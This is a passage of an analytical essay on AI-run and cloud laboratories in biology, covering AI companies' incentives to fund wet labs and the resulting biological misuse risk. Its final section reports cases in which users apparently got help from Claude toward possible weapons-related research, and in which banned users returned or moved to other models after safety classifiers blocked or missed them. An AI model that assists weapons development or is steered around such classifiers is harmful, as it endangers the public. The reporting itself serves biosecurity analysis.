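Much of molecular biology consists of moving tiny quantities of liquid between containers, according to a Guardian report on remote research. A liquid-handling robot can do this for hundreds of samples without tiring or losing count, but somebody has to program it. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026) calls this set-up surprisingly slow and describes an AI system that translates a scientist's goals into the robot's language. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company that sells laboratory automation, says in *What is an autonomous lab?* that many automated systems are underused because their designers optimised them for one or two workflows.

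A cloud laboratory brings many such machines together and runs experiments for remote customers, who send instructions through software and receive data. In a closed loop, an AI model proposes experiments and uses the results to plan the next round. This gives the model some of the fast feedback it gets in software, because robots can test hundreds of ideas side by side and work overnight. Robots can't speed up the reactions themselves, so the time those reactions take still limits the overall gain, as Amdahl's law describes.

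### GPT-5 at Ginkgo Bioworks

OpenAI and Ginkgo built a closed loop to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free protein synthesis, in which scientists take the protein-making machinery out of cells and run it in a mixture instead of growing cells. The ingredients interact, so finding a cheap recipe takes a lot of trial and error. GPT-5 proposed recipes for a standard fluorescent test protein, and Ginkgo's robots mixed them and measured the results.

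Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 recipes in six months. The cost of making protein fell by 40%, from $698 a gram, the best published figure, to $422. Their figures imply that the mixture became about 23% cheaper per litre and produced 27% more protein (0.77/1.27 ≈ 0.6 of the old cost per gram). Michael Jewett, the Stanford bioengineer whose laboratory held the earlier record, called the result "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

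The 36,000 experiments were all variations on one experiment. Ginkgo's staff wrote every program the robots ran, and GPT-5 chose amounts from a list of available ingredients. Staff also prepared the materials, loaded and unloaded the machines, and solved practical problems. In early notes, GPT-5 identified variation of more than 40% in the results from supposedly identical samples. Staff tested ingredients by hand and changed several so the robots could dispense them accurately, after which the typical variation was 17%. They also bought some of the extra ingredients GPT-5 suggested and, after the third round, improved the DNA and the cell extract.

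It is hard to say how much GPT-5 contributed. Performance jumped in the fourth round, when the model also first had internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. Smith and colleagues report no comparison with human scientists or ordinary optimisation software given the same robots and number of attempts. The project therefore shows that the whole system worked, but not that it needed GPT-5.

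Robots also had human help in producing the headline figure, which comes from follow-up tests that people ran by hand in small tubes. In the robots' plates, the $422 recipe yielded only about a tenth as much protein per litre, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. Another recipe yielded much more in the plates, nearly three times the previous best for that format.

Only two of 480 plates that GPT-5 designed had serious flaws when the robots ran them, but this low error rate reflects the validation software as well as the model. The software had already rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. To allow for these rejections, the researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed.

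OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one cell-free system, and that the practical work still needed experienced operators. When the researchers tried one of the recipes on 12 other proteins, they detected nine, and only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test. The loop was good at improving a single step with a quick numerical score. A weapons programme has many different steps, and past programmes suggest that connecting them is a large part of the difficulty.

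### When people carried out the model's ideas

OpenAI had earlier tested GPT-5's ideas with human scientists doing the laboratory work. In *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), the model suggested changes to a standard laboratory method, scientists tried them and returned the measurements, and the model used these to suggest more changes. The best combination made the method 79 times as efficient as the original. The researchers kept the prompts the same and gave no scientific guidance, so the ideas are more clearly the model's own than in the Ginkgo project. But the scientists were already competent at laboratory work, and the study doesn't show what a novice would have achieved with the same suggestions.

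The study also included a robot that follows instructions written in plain English. The robot compared one of the model's improved methods with the standard method and found a 2.13-fold gain, close to the 2.39-fold gain that people measured. But its absolute yields were about ten times lower than theirs, and OpenAI lists the finer points of manual technique among the skills it still lacked. A robot that performs every method equally badly can still rank them correctly, which is enough for a researcher comparing methods but much less useful to someone who needs the product.

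### From one workflow to many

Teran's spring 2026 scan for the Nuclear Threat Initiative drew on expert interviews completed by the beginning of April. The experts knew of the Ginkgo result but still described cloud laboratories as largely "monomodular", able to automate particular workflows but not to switch between tasks as a human researcher does. They saw a significant constraint in the gap between what AI can do on a computer and physical work in a laboratory.

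In August 2026, Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* introduced a common way for AI agents to operate equipment. Laboratory machines from different manufacturers usually can't communicate with each other, so specialists spend weeks or months connecting them. The standard gives each machine a driver, which is software that accepts simple commands such as reading or setting a temperature. Users also describe the machine in ordinary language, including its safety limits and details that aren't clear from the code alone. According to Anthropic, this cuts the connection work to hours or minutes.

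Some of that information previously existed only in manuals or in the heads of experienced users. Collins would call this weak tacit knowledge. The standard gives people a reason to write it down. Once one user has described a machine, every agent connected to that machine can use the description.

The first results come from partners who had early access. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used an agent to coordinate equipment across three computers with incompatible interfaces, and ran one kind of experiment about three times faster than before. At the Janelia research campus in Virginia, a scientist integrated a microscope system that had needed seven separate programs. These reports are encouraging, but they come from experts using their own equipment and don't show how much the standard would help a beginner.

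At the drug company Genentech, foam in some samples caused errors, and researchers had to guide Claude to see that the problem was physical and couldn't be fixed by changing the software. Anthropic says that Claude's physical and spatial reasoning still requires expert oversight. The standard also doesn't yet work with machines that have no programming interface.

The second project, AutoDNA, is a more flexible laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It uses several AI agents to search the literature, design an experiment, write the code, run the machines and revise the plan. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) reports that AutoDNA's builders published the work in *Nature* on November 4. In one demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly after 11,382 hardware operations. A laboratory would need a failure rate below about one in 16,000 per operation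 to have an even chance of completing that many without a failure. AutoDNA did not have to be that reliable, because people could step in.

Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and replenished its materials, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, not cells or animals. Turner concludes that the paper does not establish that novices could do dangerous work or measure how much help they would get. But he adds that the person requesting an experiment need not supply the expertise that supports it.

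AutoDNA weakens the claim that automated laboratories can only repeat one workflow, at least within its own branch of biology. It provides less evidence about whether they can detect when something has gone wrong. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems that make laboratory work differ from the plan. A robot can carry out every instruction correctly on the wrong sample, and the model will then reason from a false result.

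The experts Teran interviewed expected agents and laboratories to become more closely connected within 6 to 18 months. They thought continuous cycles of design, testing and retraining might remove the need for wet-lab expertise within two to five years. People have long made premature predictions about de-skilling, which is a reason to be cautious about that date. But AutoDNA appeared only seven months after the interviews ended, so their first forecast already looks sound.

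### Cost and flexibility

Automation has been inflexible partly because it takes so long to set up. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers spend 200 hours preparing a robot for a new workflow, and each run then saves two hours of manual work. The robot saves time overall only after 100 runs, so it is worth preparing for screening thousands of recipes but not for an experiment that a scientist will do five times. If AI cut the preparation to four hours, the robot would save time after two runs. Software that connects machines and writes their instructions could therefore matter more than faster robots.

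Smith and colleagues say that materials, rather than staff, account for most of the expense of experiments in autonomous laboratories, so cheaper planning and labour don't make experiments nearly free the way they can in software. Equipment is becoming easier for small groups to buy. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions liquid handlers that cost about $16,000 and free software to control them. The post adds that such machines work with a limited range of other instruments, still require biological knowledge and have their own hardware problems.

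### Who can get access

The post was a reply to a podcast guest who had estimated that there were "dozens, maybe a hundred" cloud laboratories. According to the post, only a handful sell services to outside scientists and companies. A 2025 review by RAND identified 15 cloud laboratory organisations worldwide, but most seem to be private companies' internal facilities. Contracts with one well-known provider reportedly start above $250,000 a year, and a new customer has to work with the provider's staff to adapt an experiment to its machines and software. For now, using a cloud laboratory is more like commissioning a research project than renting computing power, so these laboratories do little to help a novice with no money or institution.

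Trained scientists and established organisations can use automated laboratories more easily. A scientist who lacks one practical skill could benefit from access to a laboratory that can already do that work, which fits Moulange's argument that AI helps people in the middle of the range most. Governments and large companies can build their own facilities, and Deutscher (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* that one AI company has now done so.

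American legislators want to widen access for legitimate research. NSCEB's *Cloud LAB Act* (2026), from a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security, summarises their proposal. The National Science Foundation would establish a national network of cloud laboratories to produce high-quality biological data and give researchers more access to automated equipment. Members of both parties introduced the House version, the *Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act of 2026*, on March 4. The network would admit users whom the price of commercial contracts now excludes, so it would have to rely more on its own rules about users and experiments to limit access.

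### Does concentration make oversight easier?

Commercial cloud laboratories can be easier to monitor than a person working alone at a bench. The company knows who its customers are, its staff help to set up their work, and its software can record every instruction, whereas a person working alone leaves no comparable record. Regulators also have few facilities to supervise as long as only a few companies offer the service. According to the forum post, anyone with a dangerous project would probably face awkward questions from a provider, and cloud laboratories are a small part of present biological risk.

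The post recommends that providers check requests for hazards, verify their customers, and follow common standards backed by law, much as in synthesis screening. Turner would add controls on who can use a laboratory, records of who authorised each experiment, and tests of the whole system, including of whether its screening recognises prohibited work.

The checks in the published systems mostly test whether an experiment can be carried out, rather than whether anyone should do it. OpenAI and Ginkgo's validation software checked whether the robots could carry out a design. AutoDNA simulates its instructions before running them, which can catch a mistake such as measuring a sample that isn't there. "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity," the computer scientist James Zou wrote in a commentary that Turner quotes.

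Automation also removes people who might notice misuse. In an ordinary laboratory, colleagues see much of what happens, and eurydicelives counts on them to notice a suspicious project. The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks worries that a scientist could start an AutoDNA experiment and then lose track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, agrees that AutoDNA would need a dedicated biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorisation and the ability to pause an experiment. Without such measures, nobody may read the logs, even if they are complete. This lack of oversight matters most if an AI system acts by itself.

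International rules are also still adapting to cloud laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Laboratories in the cloud* (2019) described a closed meeting in Paris where Australia Group delegates practised with plastic pipettes while considering how to deal with the robotic equivalent. Brockmann, Héau and Maletta still counted cloud laboratories among the challenges for export controls in *Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (2025). Governments wrote those controls mainly for companies that ship goods, but a cloud laboratory may sell a foreign customer only remote work and data.

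The advantage of having few facilities may also be temporary. Cheaper machines and easier connections let more organisations automate their own laboratories, where no outside provider reviews the work. Anthropic plans to make its hardware standard open source, and any company's AI model can use it, so safeguards built into Claude would cover only some uses of the standard. Anthropic says it will use the preview to develop safety tests and stronger protections against misuse, and will publish its findings as guidance when it releases the standard, but each laboratory will decide whether to follow that guidance.

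## Do AI companies have a commercial reason to fund laboratory biology?

How fast automated laboratories spread depends on who is willing to pay to build and run them. Premise 6 of the argument is the prediction that AI companies will not build laboratory capacity, because software earns them more than laboratories would. The companies' purchases and building projects in 2026 make this hard to accept as stated, although their accounts show why people find it plausible.

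### Why software is the better business

In October 2026, Anthropic applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq exchange, which required it to publish detailed accounts. A Chinese analysis of the filing, 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*, gives revenue of $16.286 billion for the first half of 2026, fourteen times the $1.163 billion of a year earlier. About 80% of it came from customers who pay by use, and the rest from subscriptions. Growth then slowed, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, more than for the whole first half.

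Programmers are among the heaviest users. In the third quarter, people on Anthropic's plan for large organisations who did not use Claude Code, its programming agent, spent less than $75 a month on average. The top 5% of those who did use it spent about 20 times as much, up to roughly $1,500. 华尔街见闻's summary claims that Claude Code users in general spend 20 times as much, but the figures compare only the heaviest users with the average for people who did not use it. They still show that programming can bring in much more revenue per user. An agent that writes, tests and repairs code can run a model for hours, while someone who asks a chatbot a few questions uses very little computing.

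Software also gains customers quickly. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude Code first appeared as a research preview in February 2025. Anthropic released a similar agent for office work in January 2026, which people adopted even faster. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. It is too early for a detailed comparison with OpenAI, because Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to list its shares only next year.

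Software also needs new facilities. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. But the same chips can serve a bank in the morning and Anthropic's own researchers in the afternoon, whereas a room for growing cells is useful only to biologists.

Software also appeals to AI companies because a model that programs well can help build its successor. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making this Anthropic's core business plan, which the company calls "closing the loop", and notes a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. A new treatment for muscular dystrophy would not help build the next model, so executives choosing between another programmer and another biologist have an extra reason to choose the programmer.

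Drug development looks like a poor investment by comparison. OpenAI says it takes roughly 10 to 15 years on average to go from choosing a biological target to approval in the United States. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb reports, in an article it paid to publish, that only one in ten medicines that enter clinical development becomes an approved therapy. That figure leaves out projects that fail earlier. Economists commonly estimate the cost of one approved drug, including failures, at about $1 billion to more than $2 billion. Much of the variation comes from how they count failed projects and the cost of tying up money for so long.

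Delay and the risk of failure can greatly reduce a project's value. Suppose a drug project has a one-in-ten chance of producing a medicine worth $5 billion when regulators approve it in ten years. Investors value future money less than money today, and at a discount rate of 10% a year the project is worth about $193 million now (0.1 × $5 billion / 1.1¹⁰). A software project with an even chance of being worth $1 billion in a year is worth about $455 million now, more than twice as much, even though the drug would be worth five times as much as the software if both succeeded. These figures are invented and ignore the cost of running each project.

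Laboratories also bring risks that a software company can avoid. Staff may have accidents, and patients in a trial may come to harm. Drug companies might hesitate to share confidential data with a supplier that is developing its own medicines. All this suggests that an AI company should sell software to biologists and leave the experiments to them.

Anthropic seemed especially likely to do that. eMarketer's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* describes the company as "hyperfocused" on business customers and coding. Anthropic had stayed out of image generators, browsers and shopping tools, and eMarketer expected it to spend much of its new money on computing.

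### What the companies did

Anthropic has built a wet lab. *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, reports that it is in the San Francisco Bay Area, citing two anonymous sources. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed on the record that the lab exists. He said that the final test in biology is still real laboratory work and will be for a while, and that life sciences is already one of Anthropic's biggest areas of investment by headcount and resources. He has reasons to make the area he runs sound important, but job advertisements support his account. Anthropic was looking for someone to expand purchasing and other operations, and for a specialist in biochemical measurement.

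One of the anonymous sources said that Anthropic wants Claude to direct robots through experiments with limited human intervention. A spokesperson said the company considers human oversight essential for safety. According to Premise 5, AI systems in biology lack robots, facilities and experimental data, so Anthropic is working on capacity that it would neglect if the argument were right. The work is at an early stage, and Kauderer-Abrams says that the use of AI to automate laboratory work has barely begun.

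Anthropic's work in biology has grown quickly. According to *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big* (SynBioBeta, 2026), Kauderer-Abrams had arrived only ten months before SynBioBeta's 2026 conference to lead a team that barely existed. In June he announced that Anthropic would run its own preclinical drug programmes (the stage before trials in people) in areas that traditional companies do not find financially attractive.

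Anthropic acquired the first of these programmes by buying Mithril Medicine, a company developing treatments for two rare inherited muscle diseases. 凤凰网's *只有一个人的制药公司，被Anthropic在IPO前收购了* (2026) reports that the sale took place in July for an undisclosed price, when Mithril's only full-time employee was its founder, Cody Tranbarger. The company had venture capital and part-time scientific advisers. Eleven outside laboratories did its experiments, while Claude handled much of the paperwork and coordination. One treatment went from an idea to a first test in mice in under 18 months. In that test, mice given the highest dose had about twice the grip strength of untreated mice.

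Mithril made a fast start but is still far from a product. Human trials could begin at the end of 2028 at the earliest, if the results stay good, according to 龙's *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药！收购“一人药企”，联手6大巨头，最新研发进度曝光*. Most of Anthropic's other drug work is also still preclinical. In *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), Anthropic names six partner organisations and says it plans to scale up the work substantially.

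Other companies have also moved into biology and drug development. OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind and related tools for life-sciences research, and in October 2026 it bought Orchestra Bio. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) describes it as a start-up whose AI agents help drug companies manage development. Google DeepMind spun off Isomorphic Labs to design medicines with AI. The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup* reports that Isomorphic's drug candidates are now entering clinical trials. It also reports that the chip maker Nvidia and the drug company Eli Lilly announced a joint laboratory in January 2026, which will cost up to $1 billion over five years.

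Some AI companies had paid for laboratory biology by the autumn of 2026, so the claim that they will not is false if taken literally. But "investing in biology" covers several different activities, and most of the deals that made headlines did not buy any laboratory equipment.

### Selling software, hiring laboratories and owning one

An AI company can sell software to biologists without running experiments itself. Anthropic's main product for them is Claude Science, which R&D World describes as a workbench that combines more than 60 scientific databases and connectors. One agent divides a job among specialist agents, and another checks the citations and calculations. The program runs on a laboratory's own computers, so large or sensitive datasets can stay there. Anthropic has also agreed to supply Claude to more than 30,000 Bristol Myers Squibb employees, according to Fierce Pharma's *BMS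 taps Anthropic’s Claude for enterprise-wide AI adoption*.

The largest reported purchase came in April 2026, when Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio for roughly $400 million. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million* (Muppidi and Palazzolo) attributes that figure to one person with knowledge of the deal. Anthropic has confirmed the purchase but will not comment on the price. *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic paid in stock and that Coefficient had fewer than ten people, most of them former computational biologists at Genentech. R&D World counts eight, or about $50 million per person. Anthropic was paying for people who know how to build software for drug research. OpenAI's purchase of Orchestra Bio was similar but probably much smaller, since Orchestra had raised only about $20 million before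 the sale, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI Acquires Orchestra Bio, a Software Startup Backed by Roughly $20 Million* (2026).

These deals fit the incentive argument quite well. A firm that makes its money from software has found new customers for it, who bear the expense and risk of the experiments.

AI companies also pay outside laboratories to run experiments. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested the proteins that Claude designed in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, and OpenAI used Ginkgo's robots in the same way. The AI company pays for particular experiments and can stop at any time, while the laboratory buys the machines, trains the staff and holds the permits. The money still supports physical capacity, because a contract laboratory with more orders can buy more machines and sell the extra capacity to any other customer it accepts.

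Owning a laboratory is the strongest commitment, since the rent and salaries continue whether or not there is anything to test. Kauderer-Abrams says Anthropic chose to have its own for speed and first-hand experience, and still sends work outside when that is efficient. The time saved adds up when each experiment depends on the one before. If an outside laboratory takes three weeks to return a result and an in-house team takes one, ten successive rounds take 30 weeks outside and 10 in-house. These numbers are hypothetical, but 20 weeks is a long time for a company that may release several models in a year.

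The purpose of Anthropic's own laboratory is less clear. After the Reuters interview, a spokesperson clarified that it was not for drug discovery specifically and declined to elaborate. Anthropic does run drug programmes, but it has not said that it runs them in that laboratory. Mithril's history suggests that outside laboratories may still do much of the work, and that AI can make owning a laboratory less necessary, because one person with Claude could keep 11 contractors organised, a job that used to take a team.

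Alphabet, Google's parent, set up Isomorphic Labs as a separate company. A separate company can raise its own money from investors who expect to wait ten years, and a failed drug or a lawsuit is less likely to damage the parent. Alphabet can therefore profit from drug development without turning its search business into a drug company, which partly answers the objection that drug development suits a software company badly.

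### Small sums beside the computing bill

The reported price of Coefficient Bio, $400 million, is one two-thousandth of Anthropic's $800 billion in computing commitments. At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic takes in $400 million of revenue in a little over two days. If spending reveals priorities, Anthropic puts computing far ahead of biology.

Other comparisons make the purchase look larger. Coefficient's price was about 40% of Anthropic's first quarterly operating profit, which 华尔街见闻 reported as $974 million for the second quarter of 2026. The $800 billion covers promises for years ahead, while the acquisition was a single transaction. Anthropic also paid in shares, so it did not have to give up any computing.

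The share of its budget that an AI company spends on biology is a poor guide to whether laboratory capacity will grow, because even a small share could make the company a large funder of experimental biology. At its third-quarter rate, 1% of Anthropic's revenue would come to about $670 million a year. That is more than three times what Nvidia and Eli Lilly plan to spend on their joint laboratory in an average year. Mithril reached experiments in mice with one employee, which suggests that some useful work costs far less.

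The commercial half of the argument depends on AI companies' spending on laboratory biology staying small in absolute terms. Evidence that software gets a hundred or a thousand times more does not show that it will. Public figures don't show how much goes to experiments either, because the reported sums are mostly prices for software companies and Anthropic's spending on its own laboratory is not public.

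### Revenue, data, mission and reputation

Drug companies are attractive customers. MedCity News puts the industry's spending on bringing new treatments to market at hundreds of billions of dollars a year. It also reports a comparison between Claude Science and AI for programming, which began by completing lines of code and now does much of the work by itself. How much drug companies would spend on AI depends on whether biologists come to use it as programmers do. If each of Bristol Myers Squibb's 30,000 employees spent $75 a month, the upper limit of the average for users without Claude Code, the company's contract with Anthropic would bring in $27 million a year, less than four hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If they used agents as intensively as the top programmers, it would bring in about $540 million a year. The actual contract may work quite differently, but Anthropic clearly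 has a reason to build biology products that run long tasks.

Early results show that some of this demand is for work such as document review, which an AI company can sell without running a laboratory. 龙 describes a test at Enveda, one of Anthropic's partners, in which Claude checked 1,061 pages of manufacturing documents. Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found, flagged seven more, and cut the reviewers' time from over 25 hours to under three.

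The case for AI companies paying for experiments is that software cannot finish the work alone. Divergence Labs, another partner, is developing a treatment for food allergies. Claude produced about 35,000 antibody designs for it in roughly a month, almost autonomously. Early laboratory screening found 23 promising candidates for the two parts of the intended drug. When AI can produce designs with little effort, testing becomes the bottleneck, and each additional test can become more valuable. A company that has already solved the design problem can therefore have a reason to fund laboratory work, even though the incentive argument treats the slowness of laboratories as a reason for AI companies to stay away.

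Bristol Myers Squibb hopes that AI will double the odds of success in drug development. If AI raised the odds of the imaginary drug project in the earlier calculation to two in ten and cut its length to five years, the project's value today would rise from $193 million to about $621 million, more than that of the software project. Nobody has shown that AI can do either, and clinical trials would make it very hard to save five years. But the commercial case against drug development is strongest if AI does not improve it much, and an AI company would find it awkward to assume that about its own product.

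A laboratory can also produce data. Public databases contain mostly successful experiments, but a model that plans experiments needs to learn from failures too. For example, a team at BigHat Biosciences, which combines AI with an automated laboratory, tested about 1,010 variants of drug molecules in ten weeks. Partway through, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and changed both the measures of success and the plan for later experiments. An AI company that follows this work learns where its model goes wrong. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, quotes Anthropic's view that close involvement in real drug programmes is the best way to find and remove bottlenecks.

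The laboratory, which is "not for drug discovery specifically", may exist to produce data, although that is an inference. This motive is also commercial, but indirectly, because the laboratory can pay for itself by making Claude more useful to customers, without selling anything or discovering a medicine. Nvidia has a similar interest, since a drug industry that relies more on AI will need more chips.

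Anthropic's plan to work where drug companies see no profit is harder to explain by sales, because treatments for rare childhood diseases have few buyers. If Anthropic wanted revenue from medicines, it would probably start somewhere else, so its mission has to be part of the explanation. Kauderer-Abrams calls the life sciences by far the biggest opportunity for AI to benefit the world. Dario Amodei also has a personal reason. He has written that his father died of a disease a few years before a cure arrived.

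Anthropic's managers have unusual freedom to act on such statements, though executives often make them and a company preparing to sell shares has an interest in sounding noble. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so the law permits a biology programme but does not require one. The founders will together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust will have the power to choose most of the directors, so outside shareholders would find it hard to close the laboratory.

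AI companies also have a reputational reason to fund laboratory biology. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic wants results before its staff and the public lose faith that AI's benefits justify the jobs it destroys and the danger it may pose to life. A treatment for a fatal childhood disease would do far more to ease those doubts than a faster way to write code. But a few visible successes would be enough, and a laboratory accident would make the doubts worse. Concern for reputation therefore better explains a modest, carefully chosen programme than a very large one.

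These motives are hard to tell apart from outside because they all lead to the same first steps, but they would lead to different behaviour if money ran short. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, about a sixth of what it has committed to spend on computing, so it depends on future revenue to pay for the rest. If growth slowed badly, a laboratory that improves the company's main product would be safer from cuts than one that exists to treat diseases nobody else will pay to treat.

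### What is left of the claim

The evidence suggests that AI companies have less commercial reason to fund laboratory biology than software. They earn far more from software than from biology, spend far more on computing than on laboratories, and prefer to let others own the equipment where they can. This helps explain why software moved first, and makes it likely that most of their money will keep going to software, at least while programming agents sell as well as they do now.

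Premise 6 is wrong as stated. Anthropic has built a laboratory, bought drug programmes and announced plans to expand them, even though software was growing faster than almost any business in history. One company with an unusual legal structure and a former biologist as chief executive is weak evidence that all AI companies will own laboratories, and in the projects described so far, OpenAI's partners did the laboratory work. But premise 7, the forecast that the gap between software and biology will last, fails if even one capable company does this work and others can buy the results.

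Other organisations could also fund laboratory biology. Drug companies already own laboratories and have a commercial reason to automate them. On Anthropic's product page *Claude Team plan for scientists*, Genentech's head of research, Aviv Regev, says that Claude is helping to lay the foundation for "the autonomous labs of the future". In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced partnerships with two non-profit research institutes, the Allen Institute and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which will use Claude in their own research. Even if AI companies sold only software, these customers could connect it to their robots.

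The incentive argument is most useful for judging how fast laboratory biology will develop and in what direction. Companies have a commercial reason to fund laboratories that answer questions customers will pay for, such as whether an antibody binds or a protein stays stable, but not to fund the particular skills a weapons project would need. Some equipment and methods will still serve both purposes. How much of the new capacity would be useful for harm depends on the particular laboratories and their controls, and can't be estimated from revenue figures.

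## Would misuse risk fall if AI companies stayed out of laboratories?

Suppose premise 6 were true and no AI company paid for experiments. That would make biological misuse less likely only if company laboratories had been giving would-be attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. An attacker needs advice and somewhere to work. A developer can train a model that gives good advice without owning a laboratory, and an attacker couldn't use the developer's laboratory anyway.

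### What models learn without a laboratory

General models learn most of their biology from published text, and that was enough to worry their developers. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, the company switched on stronger protections against helping with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, as a precaution after the model did better on its tests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that Anthropic has operated its own laboratory only since spring 2026, about a year after that precaution. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, which it believed could give a malicious user abilities unavailable anywhere else. The laboratory had opened only that spring, so it is unlikely to explain much of the model's ability.

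Work on software also makes models more useful in biology, so a company that cared only about programmers would still produce models that were better at biology. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* credits coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with making computational biology more accessible, because a researcher can describe a goal and leave the agent to write and repair the code. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a distilled model can help people achieve dangerous things in biology even when the copied answers contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over.

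If AI companies stayed out of laboratories, the fall in misuse risk would depend on how much laboratory data add to what models learn from text. Suppose a trained team attempting misuse has a 4% chance of success without AI, 8% with a model trained on text, and 9% with a model that has also learned from experiments. Staying out would then remove only one of the five percentage points that AI adds. If the experiments raised the team's chance to 16% instead, staying out would remove eight of the twelve points. Nobody has measured the real figures, so anyone who concludes that staying out would greatly reduce misuse risk is assuming that they are closer to the second case.

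### What laboratory data could add

Laboratory data probably matter, because they include the failures that public databases mostly lack. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier to misuse, a company that turns it into training data is doing work that could directly lower that barrier, even if it only wants to cure diseases.

According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), some experts warn that training models on data linking a virus's genetics to its behaviour could make dangerous pathogens easier to create. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic's laboratory does not handle pathogens that can infect people, and human scientists do all the physical work, so the laboratory is more likely to improve a model's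 general practical skill than to produce the data these scientists fear most. General skill could still help an attacker, whichever laboratory the model learned it from.

A company can also learn from laboratory experiments without owning a laboratory. For Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, two outside organisations tested proteins designed by Claude Mythos 5.1, and nearly 50% bound to their targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes a competition, announced with Adaptyv Bio in September 2026, that will pay for laboratory tests of more than 5,000 designs. Anthropic's partner research institutes are another possible source of experimental data. To keep such data out of its models, a company would have to turn down contracts, competitions and partnerships as well as give up its own laboratories. Few people who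 infer that misuse risk would fall if AI companies stayed out of laboratories have such broad restrictions in mind.

### Five cases from 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on how people may have misused its products for biological weapons development, which it believes is the first such account by any company. The report describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported such development. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

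Anthropic's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag risky requests. The safeguards had mixed results in these cases. In the first, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and informed governments and other AI companies, but the people running the service behind the request returned within days. They also sent other companies' models biology questions that Claude would refuse. In the second case, the safeguards limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, and Anthropic judged that the help the researcher received was mostly clerical.

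The other three users met less resistance. One got Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The last two worked largely unhindered, because Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and these two users were experts doing new research that could lead to medicines. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve.

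Nobody outside the projects knows what the scientists intended, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the research in the first case was meant for weapons, but that such work at a military institution is concerning (*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and it gave no number for the rest.

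Two former US officials who read the report before publication were alarmed. Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense, described the users as state-sponsored weapons developers, which is more than Anthropic claims. Susan Monarez, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances.

Other experts were sceptical. Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026, *Anthropic report*) that it is impossible to tell whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens already threaten public health, and military institutes also study disease to protect their own troops. He would want to know about the scientists' publications, funding and institutions. A second expert, who asked to remain anonymous, thought the scientists could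 have been legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

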